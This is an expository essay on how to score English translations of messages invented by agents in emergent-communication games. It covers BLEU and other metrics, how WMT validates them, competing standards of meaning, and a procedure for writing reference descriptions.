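# Scoring translations of agent-invented messages: what the testing of machine-translation metrics teaches

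## Agent messages, translation metrics and how a metric is tested

Emergent communication is the study of artificial agents that develop their own code while learning to solve a task together. The agents start with a channel that can carry symbols and a reward for succeeding as a pair, and over thousands of rounds they come to use the symbols in a regular way. The resulting code is a *protocol*, and one string of symbols sent in it (in some systems, one vector of numbers) is a *message*. People cannot read protocols, so several research groups have built *translators*, which turn messages into sentences of a human language. Some of these groups then score the English translations with metrics from machine translation, a field that has spent more than twenty years checking its metrics against human judgment.

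### The referential game

The best-known task in the field is the *referential game*, which Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, traces to the philosopher David Lewis's work of 1969. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set out a minimal version for two neural networks, a sender and a receiver:

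1. The game draws two photographs at random and makes one of them the target. The other is the distractor.
2. The sender gets both photographs and the information which one is the target.
3. The sender picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary (of 10 or 100 symbols, depending on the experiment).
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and points at one.
5. If the receiver points at the target, both networks earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

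After each batch of games, a learning rule adjusts both networks to make rewarded choices more likely. The reward is the only training signal. The networks share no weights, and a symbol has no meaning until they happen to develop a shared use for it.

Later versions allow longer messages and more distractors. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018), the sender sees only the target and sends a sequence such as "22 2 0". The receiver chooses from five candidates, so random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

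Agents can win these games with codes that look very little like a human vocabulary. In the 2016 experiments, one type of sender used only two of its 100 available symbols, and the pair still won 99% of its games. The two symbols seemed to mark a noisy split between living and non-living things. In the 2018 experiments, agents limited to two symbols per message used 31 distinct messages for 363 concepts, or about 11 concepts per message, and succeeded 92% of the time. When the limit was raised to ten symbols, they used 355 messages and succeeded 98.5% of the time.

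The choice of distractors also affects the messages. When the 2018 team drew distractors at random, similar objects tended to share a message. This tendency weakened when the team used distractors that appear alongside the target in real scenes, such as a sheep with a goat, because the agents had to tell those objects apart. A message therefore seems to carry roughly what the receiver needed during training to tell the target from the distractors, and possibly nothing more.

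An English–Italian dictionary depends on people who use both languages. A protocol is used only by the networks that developed it, so, as Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) note in *Translating Neuralese*, there are no bilingual speakers of the agents' code and a natural language, and no natural supply of parallel texts. Work on one protocol also does not obviously help with the next. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the same game from different random starting points, translated their messages for the same test images, and found almost no correlation in translation scores between runs. They infer that each run produces its own protocol. The inference is indirect, since a noisy translator could also produce uncorrelated scores, but it fits with how the symbols get their uses.

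### Training a translator with pairs and without

The most direct way to build a translator is to create the missing parallel text. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) ran a trained sender on photographs that already had human captions, paired each message with its photograph's caption, and trained a translation model on the pairs.

Levy and colleagues trained their system without pairs, using one collection of messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no record of which belongs with which. The model first learns English from a large corpus and is then trained further to adapt it to the messages. Next, it is trained by back-translation, in which it turns a message into English and learns to recover the original message from its own English, then does the same in the other direction. At the same time, it learns to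 repair corrupted sentences. Levy and colleagues assume that the two collections are similar enough in structure for the model to match them up.

Pairing by photograph has a weakness that Andreas and colleagues had already pointed out in a more general form. An agent and a person speaking in the same situation need not use their messages for the same purpose. Two cars that must cross an intersection without seeing each other could exchange exact coordinates at every step or just announce when they enter and leave, and either strategy can work. Similarly, a caption records what a person found worth mentioning in a photograph, while an agent's message records whatever helped a receiver choose. Andreas and colleagues therefore collected English phrases from people playing the same games as the agents, and matched messages to phrases by the beliefs that each would give a listener about the state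 of the game.

Yao and colleagues and Levy and colleagues both judge the translator's English by comparing it with the human captions of the photographs. Each caption serves as a *reference*, a human-written text against which a metric compares a translation.

### BLEU, worked through on one sentence

BLEU, which a team at IBM introduced in 2002, is the oldest metric still in wide use. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) states its premise, which is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness by counting the *n-grams* (runs of *n* consecutive words) that the two translations share.

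For each *n* from 1 to 4, one computes a clipped precision:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the translation},\ \text{highest count of } g \text{ in any one reference}\big)}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in the translation}}$$

where *g* runs over the different n-grams in the translation. The minimum is the clipping. Without it, a translator could output "a a a a a a a" and get full marks for single words against any reference that contains an "a".

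Precision alone would reward very short outputs, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty. With *c* the length of the translation and *r* the length of the reference (the closest in length, if there are several),

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Take the caption "a giraffe stands next to a tall tree" as the reference, and suppose that a translator outputs "a giraffe stands next to a zebra". The only word in the output without a match is "zebra", and it spoils one n-gram at every length:

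| n | n-grams in the output | matches in the reference | precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 6/7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |

The product of the four precisions is 3/7, and its fourth root is 0.809. The output has seven words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty is e^(−1/7), or 0.867. The BLEU score is 0.809 × 0.867 = 0.70, which many papers would multiply by 100 and report as 70.

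The output "one giraffe standing beside an enormous tree" would convey the caption much better than the sentence with the imaginary zebra, which gets 0.70. But it would score zero, because it shares only "giraffe" and "tree" with the reference and no pair of adjacent words, so p₂ is zero and so is the whole product.

Judging BLEU on a single sentence is a little unfair, because its inventors meant it for whole test sets. BLEU adds up the matches over all the sentences before dividing, so one sentence without a match has little effect on the score. Common software also replaces zeros with small positive values when scoring a single sentence. But BLEU still depends on the exact wording of the reference, and adding references only partly reduces this dependence.

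### Other kinds of metric

BLEU is a *string-overlap metric*. So is chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words and therefore gives partial credit when one text has "stands" and the other has "standing". ROUGE-L, the score Yao and colleagues used, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

Embedding-based metrics look for similar meanings instead of exact matches. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model to turn each word in its context into a vector, then matches every word of the translation to the nearest words of the reference. A translation can then be given credit for "beside" where the reference has "next to".

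A *learned metric* is a model trained on past human ratings to predict the rating a new translation would get. COMET-22 takes in the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and outputs a score. The more recent MetricX-25 is built on a general language model with 12 billion parameters and was trained on public ratings from 2015 to 2023 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

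A *reference-free metric* scores the translation from the source alone. COMETKiwi works much like COMET but takes no reference as input. One can also prompt a large language model to judge the translation, with or without a reference. Either kind of model must have learned something of the source language, which it can do from existing text for Italian but not for agent messages such as "22 2 0".

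### How researchers test a metric

A metric is a formula or a model, and its scores may not reflect translation quality. *Metric validation* tests whether they do. People rate a set of translations, the metric scores the same translations, and researchers measure how well the ratings and scores agree.

People have traditionally rated translations on adequacy and fluency, which older work called fidelity and intelligibility. *Adequacy* is how much of the source's meaning the translation conveys, without additions. *Fluency* is how well the translation reads in the target language, regardless of what the source says. Lavie and colleagues open with an example that is fluent but not adequate. The Italian source is "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian", and the translation reads "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is flawless, so a reader who knows no Italian would have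 no reason to object to it.

The largest regular test of translation metrics takes place at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In its call for entries, WMT (2025) made the human reference an optional input, so that metrics with and without references could compete on the same data. The 2025 round covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For two pairs, the score was calculated from the marked errors, generally with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

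Researchers then compare the human scores with the metric's at two levels. At the *system level*, they check whether the metric ranks whole translators in the right order. Each translator gets one overall score from people and one from the metric. The most intuitive measure of agreement is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs that the metric ranks as people do. Four translators make six pairs. If people rank them A, B, C, D and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D, only the order of B and C differs, so the pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing would average 50%. The 2025 organisers used a softer version that also accounts for the statistical certainty of the difference between two translators, in both the human and the metric scores.

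*Segment-level* testing measures whether a metric scores good individual translations above bad ones. For this test, the organisers compared only translations of the same source passage, since a metric could otherwise do well just by giving lower scores to harder passages.

A metric can rank translators correctly while scoring individual sentences badly, because errors in no particular direction mostly cancel over a large test set. Errors that consistently favour one translator do not cancel. On the language pairs that had references, GPT-4.1, which the organisers prompted to act as a judge, finished in the top group for ranking systems but in the eighteenth group for scoring single segments.

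BLEU's early validation was at the system level. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate translations of 50 Chinese sentences by three machines and two humans, and BLEU correlated with the ratings at 0.96 or higher. With only five translators, two of them human, this was not an especially hard test. The researchers also varied the length of the n-grams on French and Spanish texts. Short n-grams agreed better with ratings of adequacy and long ones with ratings of fluency, and single words predicted adequacy best. This is plausible because adequacy depends more on having the right words, and long runs of matching words are hard to produce without writing decent English.

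### When nobody can read the source

All of this testing depends on people who can read the source, which is easy to overlook because machine translation has always had them. References are sometimes poor, and they are made in different ways. Professional translators wrote them from scratch for 14 of the language pairs in 2025, whereas WMT (2026) announced references that would come from correcting machine output or from synthetic generation and selection. But if a reference for "Non parliamo italiano" mentioned Spanish, any Italian speaker could show from the source that it was wrong.

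No such person exists for an agent protocol. Levy and colleagues show a translation that ends with "and a mouse", although the picture contains no mouse. They attribute the extra words to the translator's tendency to produce sentences of typical caption length, and they may well be right. But the picture establishes only that there was no mouse in front of the sender, not what the message meant. In a protocol where one message serves for eleven concepts, a faithful translation might name things that are absent from the picture.

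In the Chinese test of 2002, half of the 20 judges were native English speakers who knew no other language, and the other half were native Chinese speakers who also knew English. The two groups' ratings agreed closely, and Papineni and colleagues concluded that the monolingual judges alone were enough to validate a metric. This conclusion was justified because they had the bilingual judges' ratings for comparison. Every judge of a translated protocol is in the position of the English speakers, but with no bilingual group to check them. Such a judge can study the situations in which the agents send a message, watch what the receiver does with it, and write down what it probably means. The result is a *guessed reference*, which a metric processes exactly as it would a professional translator's work.

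## Deciding what a correct translation of an agent message is

Anyone who scores a translator for adequacy must first decide what a message means. For Italian this decision hardly comes up, because people who read Italian mostly agree about what its sentences mean. For agent messages there are three serious candidates:

- The *input standard*: a correct translation describes what the sender saw.
- The *use standard*: a correct translation describes what the message distinguishes in use. One can look for this in the inputs that trigger the message, or in the change it makes to the receiver's beliefs.
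- The *human standard*: a correct translation is what a person would say in the same situation.

The three would often agree if a protocol had one message for each kind of object, but they disagree when one message covers several kinds.

### One message for tyres, clocks and dinner plates

Suppose a sender uses the message "7 7 3" only for tyres, clocks and dinner plates, about equally often. In one round, the sender sees a bicycle tyre, and the distractor is a brick. It sends "7 7 3", and the receiver points at the tyre.

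Under the input standard, "a bicycle tyre" is a correct translation in this round. In the next round the sender sees a clock and sends the same message, and the same translation is wrong. A translator gets only the message, so unless it varies its output at random, it produces the same English for all three kinds of object. If it names one of them, it is right in about a third of the rounds. "Something round" would always be true, but it describes each picture poorly because it leaves out nearly everything the sender saw.

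The use standard reverses the verdicts. "7 7 3" does not distinguish a tyre from a clock, so "something round" is always a correct translation. "A bicycle tyre" is wrong even in the rounds with a tyre, because it adds information that the message does not contain.

The human standard gives another answer. A person distinguishing the tyre from the brick would probably say "the tyre". "The round one" would work too, but people tend to use the short, common word that English already has. If the distractor were a car tyre, the same person might say "the thin one". The correct translation would then change with the distractor, even though the message stayed the same.

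### The belief-based criterion

Andreas and colleagues turned the use standard into a formula when they matched messages to phrases by belief. They first define what a message leads a listener to believe about what the speaker is seeing, and then the distance between a message *z* and a proposed translation *z′*:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}$$

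$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[\, D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\, \|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \;\big|\; z, z' \,\big]$$

- *x_a* is what the speaker observes, and *x_b* is what the listener observes apart from the message. The capital *X_b* marks that it varies from one situation to the next.
- *p(z | x_a)* is the probability that the speaker sends *z* on seeing *x_a*, and *p(x_a, x_b)* is how common that pair of observations is.
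- *β(z, x_b)* is the listener's belief, which assigns a probability to everything the speaker might be seeing.
- *D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible *x_a* one takes the logarithm of the first belief divided by the second, then averages these logarithms using the first belief as weights. Identical beliefs give zero.
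- The expectation 𝔼 averages the divergence over situations in which both the message and the phrase are likely to occur.

The best translation is the phrase with the smallest *q*.

To apply this to "7 7 3", suppose that the world contains six equally common kinds of object (tyres, clocks, plates, bricks, books and ladders) and that the listener sees none of them. The invented beliefs below then give these divergences, in natural logarithms:

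| Text | Tyre | Clock | Plate | Each of the other three | Divergence from "7 7 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 7 3" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| "something round" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| "an object" | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.69 |
| "a bicycle tyre" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

"An object" is nearly useless as a translation, yet it scores better than "a bicycle tyre" because of the direction of the divergence. The divergence grows without limit as a translation rules out things that the message allows, and increases much less when the translation is vague. That seems reasonable if the aim is to keep readers from forming false beliefs, but a low divergence does not guarantee that a translation is informative.

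In a real referential game the listener also sees the candidates, so the choice of distractors matters. The expectation covers only situations where the phrase would plausibly occur, which for "a bicycle tyre" means rounds with a tyre. If the other picture always shows a brick or a book, both "7 7 3" and "a bicycle tyre" lead the listener to the tyre, so the divergence is zero and the formula cannot separate the two translations of the example. The divergence is positive only when a tyre appears next to a clock or a plate, where the message leaves the listener undecided and the phrase does not.

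Andreas and colleagues calculate the belief in the formula from the sender's habits. It is what an ideal listener would conclude if it knew when the sender uses each message, so calculating it is much like listing the inputs that trigger the message. It does not measure an actual receiver, which might ignore half of what the sender encodes.

Defining meaning by the receiver's actions instead can make a false translation count as correct, as an example from Andreas and colleagues shows. A listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of a shape. The speaker's language has a word for "hexagon", while the listener's has only "few" (sides) and "many". The truthful translation is "many", but that word also covers a shape of a different size, and only "few" is sure to make the listener pull the right lever. A translator that aims at correct actions would therefore choose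 "few", even though it is false.

They chose beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents, and they proved that this choice reduces performance only a little. In an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, a translation with divergence *D* lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2*D*). The guarantee is loose, since a divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.2.

### Agents that succeed on noise

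The input standard rests on the assumption that a message refers to the object in the picture, roughly as a noun does. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested this assumption on the two-picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues. They rebuilt the sender and receiver with a vocabulary of 100 symbols and trained them on photographs of 463 concepts. In one version of the game, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, such as a different beaver, which should push the agents to communicate about kinds of things.

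The researchers first checked which pictures the agents treated as similar. In the same-photograph version, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with those of the input, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. Two photographs of avocados were similar in the input (0.82) but not in the sender (−0.27). A cabin in a field and a telephone were unrelated in the input (0.02) but almost identical in the sender (0.94).

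They then replaced the pictures with vectors of random noise and let the trained agents play on. Guessing would succeed half the time:

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Finally, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, making the other vector the target the second time. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs. They infer that the sender compares the two inputs, so a symbol probably means something like "the one with more of this", where "this" is a low-level property with no English name.

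Because the agents also succeed on noise, winning the game is not evidence that their messages name objects. The symbols could still carry information about objects when the agents look at photographs. But a caption would be the wrong kind of reference for this protocol, because it describes one picture and the symbol seems to describe a relation between two.

Part of the result is due to the design, because a sender that sees only the target cannot make such comparisons, but the problem remains even then. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021), a sender saw only the target and sent one symbol to a receiver, which had to pick the target from 128 candidates. Agents that trained on identical copies of the target were right on over 90% of new photographs. On noise they still reached 43%, or 85% if they shared an image-processing network, compared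 with 0.8% by chance. Other agents trained on copies that differed in cropping, colour and blur. Their accuracy was about 10 points lower on photographs and fell to chance on noise. So the agents that played the game better had the code that was harder to translate. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) compares such codes to hash codes, short fingerprints that a program computes from the pixels without regard to what the picture shows.

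The code that failed on noise was easier to interpret, but its symbols still did not match English nouns. Dessì and colleagues looked at the pictures behind the most frequent symbols and found groups such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. A caption for one of the bird pictures might well name the species and leave out the branch.

Tyres, clocks and plates at least share a shape, and a referential game does not require even that much. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, treat a message as the set of inputs that trigger it. An ideal receiver is in doubt only when a distractor belongs to the same set as the target. With one randomly chosen distractor, the best protocol is therefore the one that minimises

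$$\sum_m P(m)^2,$$

the probability that two random inputs share a message. Only the frequencies of the messages enter this sum. A protocol that sorts pictures into equal groups at random is as good as one that puts round things together, and the only accurate translation of one of its messages might be "a tyre, a parrot or a staircase". If the receiver has to reconstruct the input instead of choosing among candidates, Ben Zion and colleagues prove that the best protocols do group similar inputs.

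Trained agents were less extreme than the theory allows. On pictures of simple shapes, inputs that produced the same message varied less than inputs grouped at random, by 18% when the agents had trained to choose and by 48% when they had trained to reconstruct. The inputs behind a message in a referential game can therefore have some content in common, but a translator's developers have to show this for their own protocol.

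### Which reference each standard needs

The input standard is popular because it needs one caption per picture, which anyone who can see the picture can write or check. Levy and colleagues, for instance, compare each translation with five captions of the sender's photograph and count only the best match, reasoning that captions vary and a good translation should resemble at least one. They use the same target photographs whether the distractors are random or all show the same kind of animal. The captions therefore stay the same, even though a message that singles out one giraffe among ten must convey something besides "giraffe".

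Captions are sometimes defensible. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a sender to label pictures with human categories while it played the game, and many of its symbols then matched the labels directly. If researchers have built in the link between symbols and objects, or at least shown that the agents fail on noise, the input standard is a tolerable approximation.

The human standard needs a record of what people say when they play the same game, with the same distractors and the same goal. Such references are natural English, and they suit a project in which people and agents will play together. But people and agents may talk for different purposes. Andreas and colleagues tested how much this matters in the game with the two cars, for which they had recorded nearly 400 rounds between people. One translator picked the phrase that people used most often in the situations where the agent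 sent the message. Another picked the phrase with the best-matching beliefs. A simulated human listener then used the translation to guess which of two situations the agent had been in. It was right 57% of the time with the belief-matched phrases but only 45% with the common ones, which was no better than the 50% it scored with random phrases. Both results are weak, and the simulated listener agreed with real people only 77% of the time.

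The use standard needs one reference for each message instead of one for each picture. Whoever writes the reference has to study many inputs that trigger the message and many that do not, and deciding how to present those inputs is a separate problem. Even then, more than one wording may fit the evidence. "Something round" and "something with a rim" describe tyres, clocks and plates equally well, and choosing between them requires testing the sender on something like an orange, which is round but has no rim. For a code like the one Bouchacourt and Baroni found, there may be no English phrase that expresses what a message means.

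An experiment can test a claim about how the receiver uses a message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a test on language models that exchange vectors. A matching message raised the receiver's accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a message from a different example left it at 9.3%. When the researchers replaced the fact given to the sender, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it chose the substituted fact. This is good evidence that the vector carries that fact, although it was easier to get because the researchers had planted the fact themselves.

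Such tests can mislead if the listener is a network that has learned to use the translations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this objection to a method for reading a language model's internal states. One network describes a state in English, a second rebuilds the state from the description, and the training rewards a close match. Šekrst and Geld argue that a close match shows only that the text identifies the state, which it may still describe wrongly. A training penalty keeps the descriptions fluent but does not make them true.

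The same could happen with "7 7 3". A network that had learned to point at any round thing when given "a bicycle tyre" would do well even though the translation was wrong. The listener in a test of use should therefore be a person who takes English words in their ordinary sense, or a model of how people use them, as in the belief-based criterion.

### Judging whether communication succeeds

Machine-translation researchers have also become more interested lately in how useful translations are for a task, partly because the usual metrics predict this poorly. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) found negligible correlation between nine metrics' scores for single segments and success on three tasks that relied on the translations, such as question answering. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), agents negotiated through translators in a version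 of the board game Diplomacy, and higher translation quality did not reliably bring better results.

In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), English speakers recorded about 1,700 requests, for example to a pharmacist, and a system translated each one into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the content, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and rated the translation. The original speaker saw these results and then judged how usable the translation was. Usability correlated at 0.63 with the share of correct answers, at 0.56 with the checker's rating and at 0.42 to 0.49 with automatic metrics. Seeing the results probably influenced the speakers, but they saw both the answers and the rating, so this does not obviously explain why usability correlated more strongly with the answers.

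In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) had a language model write a checklist for each line of film dialogue, covering its content, intent and social tone. Among a strong system's translations, 10% to 12% of those that a standard metric placed in the top quarter met no more than 60% of their criteria, while 62% to 70% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90%. Human annotators agreed with the model's verdicts 75% of the time, but this check was limited because they knew only the target language, and between 18% and 43% of the types of criteria required knowledge of the source.

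Both of these studies drew their questions or criteria from a source text that a person, or at least a language model, could read. Agent messages offer no such text, but in a referential game the question of which picture is the target has a known answer. An evaluator can give a person the translation and the candidate pictures and see which picture they choose.

However, the person should be able to tell objects apart only when the receiver can. If the receiver cannot tell a tyre from a clock when it gets "7 7 3", a faithful translation should leave the person unable to tell them apart too. A reference written by someone who saw only the tyre would fail this test, because it would let the person distinguish the two when the receiver cannot.

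## Writing references when nobody knows the language

References for agent messages have three practical sources: captions that people have already written for the sender's pictures, descriptions by people who study many inputs that led the agent to send the same message, and text from a language model that takes the agent's place in the game.

### Where the text can come from

Existing captions are by far the cheapest references. Levy and colleagues took theirs from MSCOCO, which has 117,000 photographs with five captions each, so they had references for every test image without hiring anyone. Using captions means accepting the assumptions of the input standard. Five captions of a bicycle tyre can make up for one writer's odd wording, but they cannot show that the sender uses the same message for clocks and dinner plates.

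For the use standard, one can show people inputs that trigger a message next to inputs that do not, and ask what distinguishes the two sets. This assumes that people can see the common feature, that the sample reveals it, and that an English sentence can express it.

A language model can supply text where nobody has recorded people playing. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, had language models play the agents' roles in teamwork games and trained the agents to send messages close to the models' text. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, align agents' symbols with human concepts in a similar way. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using language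 models, which are that recording people is expensive and that there is some evidence that language-model agents behave like people.

These projects use the text for training, but it could also serve as references under the human standard. This would require two assumptions. The first is that the model's text matches what a person would say, which a small sample of human play can check. The second is that the agents talk for the same purposes as people, which was the problem with the two cars at the intersection. This assumption is more reasonable for agents like those of Li and colleagues, whose training pushed their messages towards the text. If the agents learned from reward alone, nothing connects their messages to what a language model would have written.

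### Descriptions of neurons

Interpretability researchers already write descriptions from examples for single neurons in image-processing networks. As with a message, the only way to find out what a neuron stands for is to study examples, in this case the pictures it responds to strongly and those it responds to weakly.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected such descriptions to train MILAN, which describes neurons automatically. They couldn't use existing captions, which describe the scene in one image, because they needed text about what many images share. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, found the 15 images that activated each neuron most, and highlighted the regions responsible. Three people per neuron each summarised the highlighted regions in one sentence. They were told that the regions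 might show one thing or several. Writers had to pass a short test. They spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned $0.08 for it.

For one neuron the writers wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The last three descriptions may all be attempts at the same pattern, but they lead to different predictions about what activates the neuron. For example, a comb has many thin lines in a row, but they don't radiate from a common nucleus.

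Agreement between the writers, measured with BERTScore, averaged between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the model. Yet MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human ones, on four networks that were not used in its training. *DeViL* (2023) reports average scores of 0.36 to 0.38 for three systems on the same collection. The machine descriptions therefore seem to match the human ones better than the human ones match each other. A likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of descriptions learns to produce the most typical one. The higher scores do not show that it understands the neurons better than people do, and Hernandez and colleagues treat them only as a sanity check on their model.

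MILAN's writers saw only images that activated the neuron strongly, which makes it hard to notice that a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. Recall is the share of activating images that the description fits. Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

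| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a description fits the activating images measures only recall, so a description as broad as "animal" can get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a description fits by taking a correct description and randomly halving or doubling the set of images it applied to. Only five measures, including IoU and correlation, reliably fell in both cases. Recall never fell when the set was doubled, which made the description too broad.

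*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger test by the same group, using paid raters. Raters marked which images fitted a description, and the researchers correlated these marks with the neuron's activity on all kinds of images, including those that activated it only weakly. Across 200 neurons, the average correlation for five automatic description methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. Two methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because these methods use only the inputs that activate a neuron most and produce descriptions that are too specific. Descriptions of messages could do better, because a message is either sent or not, while a neuron's activity varies in degree. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a description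 just because it sounds right for a handful of examples.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also raises the possibility that some neurons have no well-defined function, so that the inputs that activate them most strongly only appear to share something. Its method constructs new inputs that show the supposed concept and checks whether the neuron responds. For "7 7 3", one could make pictures of oranges, hoops and square trays and see which trigger the message. This complements tests on real inputs but cannot replace them, because generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. If the pet neuron is described as "dog", for example, every generated dog will activate it.

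### A procedure for messages

Applied to a protocol, this work suggests the following procedure:

1. Let the trained agents play many rounds, and group the inputs by the message that they triggered. Reserve half of each group for testing.
2. For each message, draw 15 to 20 inputs at random from the other half. If the sender sees the distractors, show writers the whole round, since the message may express a comparison.
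3. Draw a similar number of inputs that triggered other messages. Include both random ones and near misses, which closely resemble the triggering inputs.
4. Ask at least three people, working independently, to write one sentence about what the first set has and the second lacks. Let them answer "I cannot tell".
5. Give each description to new people, without the examples, and ask them to sort inputs from the reserved half.
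6. Keep the descriptions that pass as references, and report how many messages have none.

The case for near misses comes from *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020), which studied groups of images from networks that had learned without human labels. Participants saw ten images from a group and had to pick which of two new images belonged to it. When the wrong image was random, they were right 72% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of group. When it came from the most similar other group, they were right only 55% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Apparently participants had often learned the general subject of a group without learning what distinguished it from the most similar one.

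The choice of near misses for a protocol depends on how similarity is measured. A network trained to recognise objects might represent an orange and a tyre as similar, which makes the orange a useful near miss for the tyre. But senders can represent similarity very differently, like the one that treated a cabin and a telephone as almost identical. Some near misses should therefore be the inputs closest to the original in the sender's own representation.

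Independent writers are useful because people focus on different details. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that annotators judging whether a statement was true of a picture tended to "zoom in" on one aspect and ignore the rest. For a picture of dogs, their answers depended on whether they thought they could recognise a pit bull. If writers discuss the pictures first, they can pick up one person's focus, which then looks like agreement.

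Letting writers give up protects against invented meanings. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) recruited people online to label images and interpret agents' messages, and let them type "N/A" when they could not describe something. Researchers could also mix in a few sets of randomly chosen inputs, for which "I cannot tell" is the right answer, to see how often writers find a pattern that isn't there. Messages without a usable description should stay in the report even though no metric can score them. If researchers drop them, the translator gets tested only on the part of the protocol that is easiest to put into English.

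The sorting test in step 5 also follows Laina and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with a written description in place of the ten examples. People then picked the right image 78% to 99% of the time. In the least uniform groups from one network, the description worked better than the examples (84% against 72%). Some groups consisted of blurry or grainy pictures of different things, and people can grasp that faster from the description "low quality photo" than from ten examples. To prevent participants from learning a group from the questions, the researchers limited each person to one question per group per day.

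A bad reference can look good when the test contains too large a share of inputs that trigger the message. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs trigger a message, and that a reference fits all ten but also fits 40 others. A test with the ten triggers and ten random other inputs will probably include none of the 40, so the reference will look perfect, even though only 10 of the 50 inputs it fits trigger the message. Adding near misses helps expose this error, but adding too many exaggerates it. Oikarinen and colleagues address this by oversampling the informative inputs and then weighting each rating by how common that input is relative to how often the test included it.

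Rater error is another difficulty with rare messages. In the same study, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a description truly fits 10 of 1,000 pictures, such a rater will correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 129. The researchers therefore combine the ratings with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{fits} \mid \text{ratings}) = \frac{P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{fits})\,P(\text{fits})}{P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{fits})\,P(\text{fits}) + P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{does not fit})\,P(\text{does not fit})}$$

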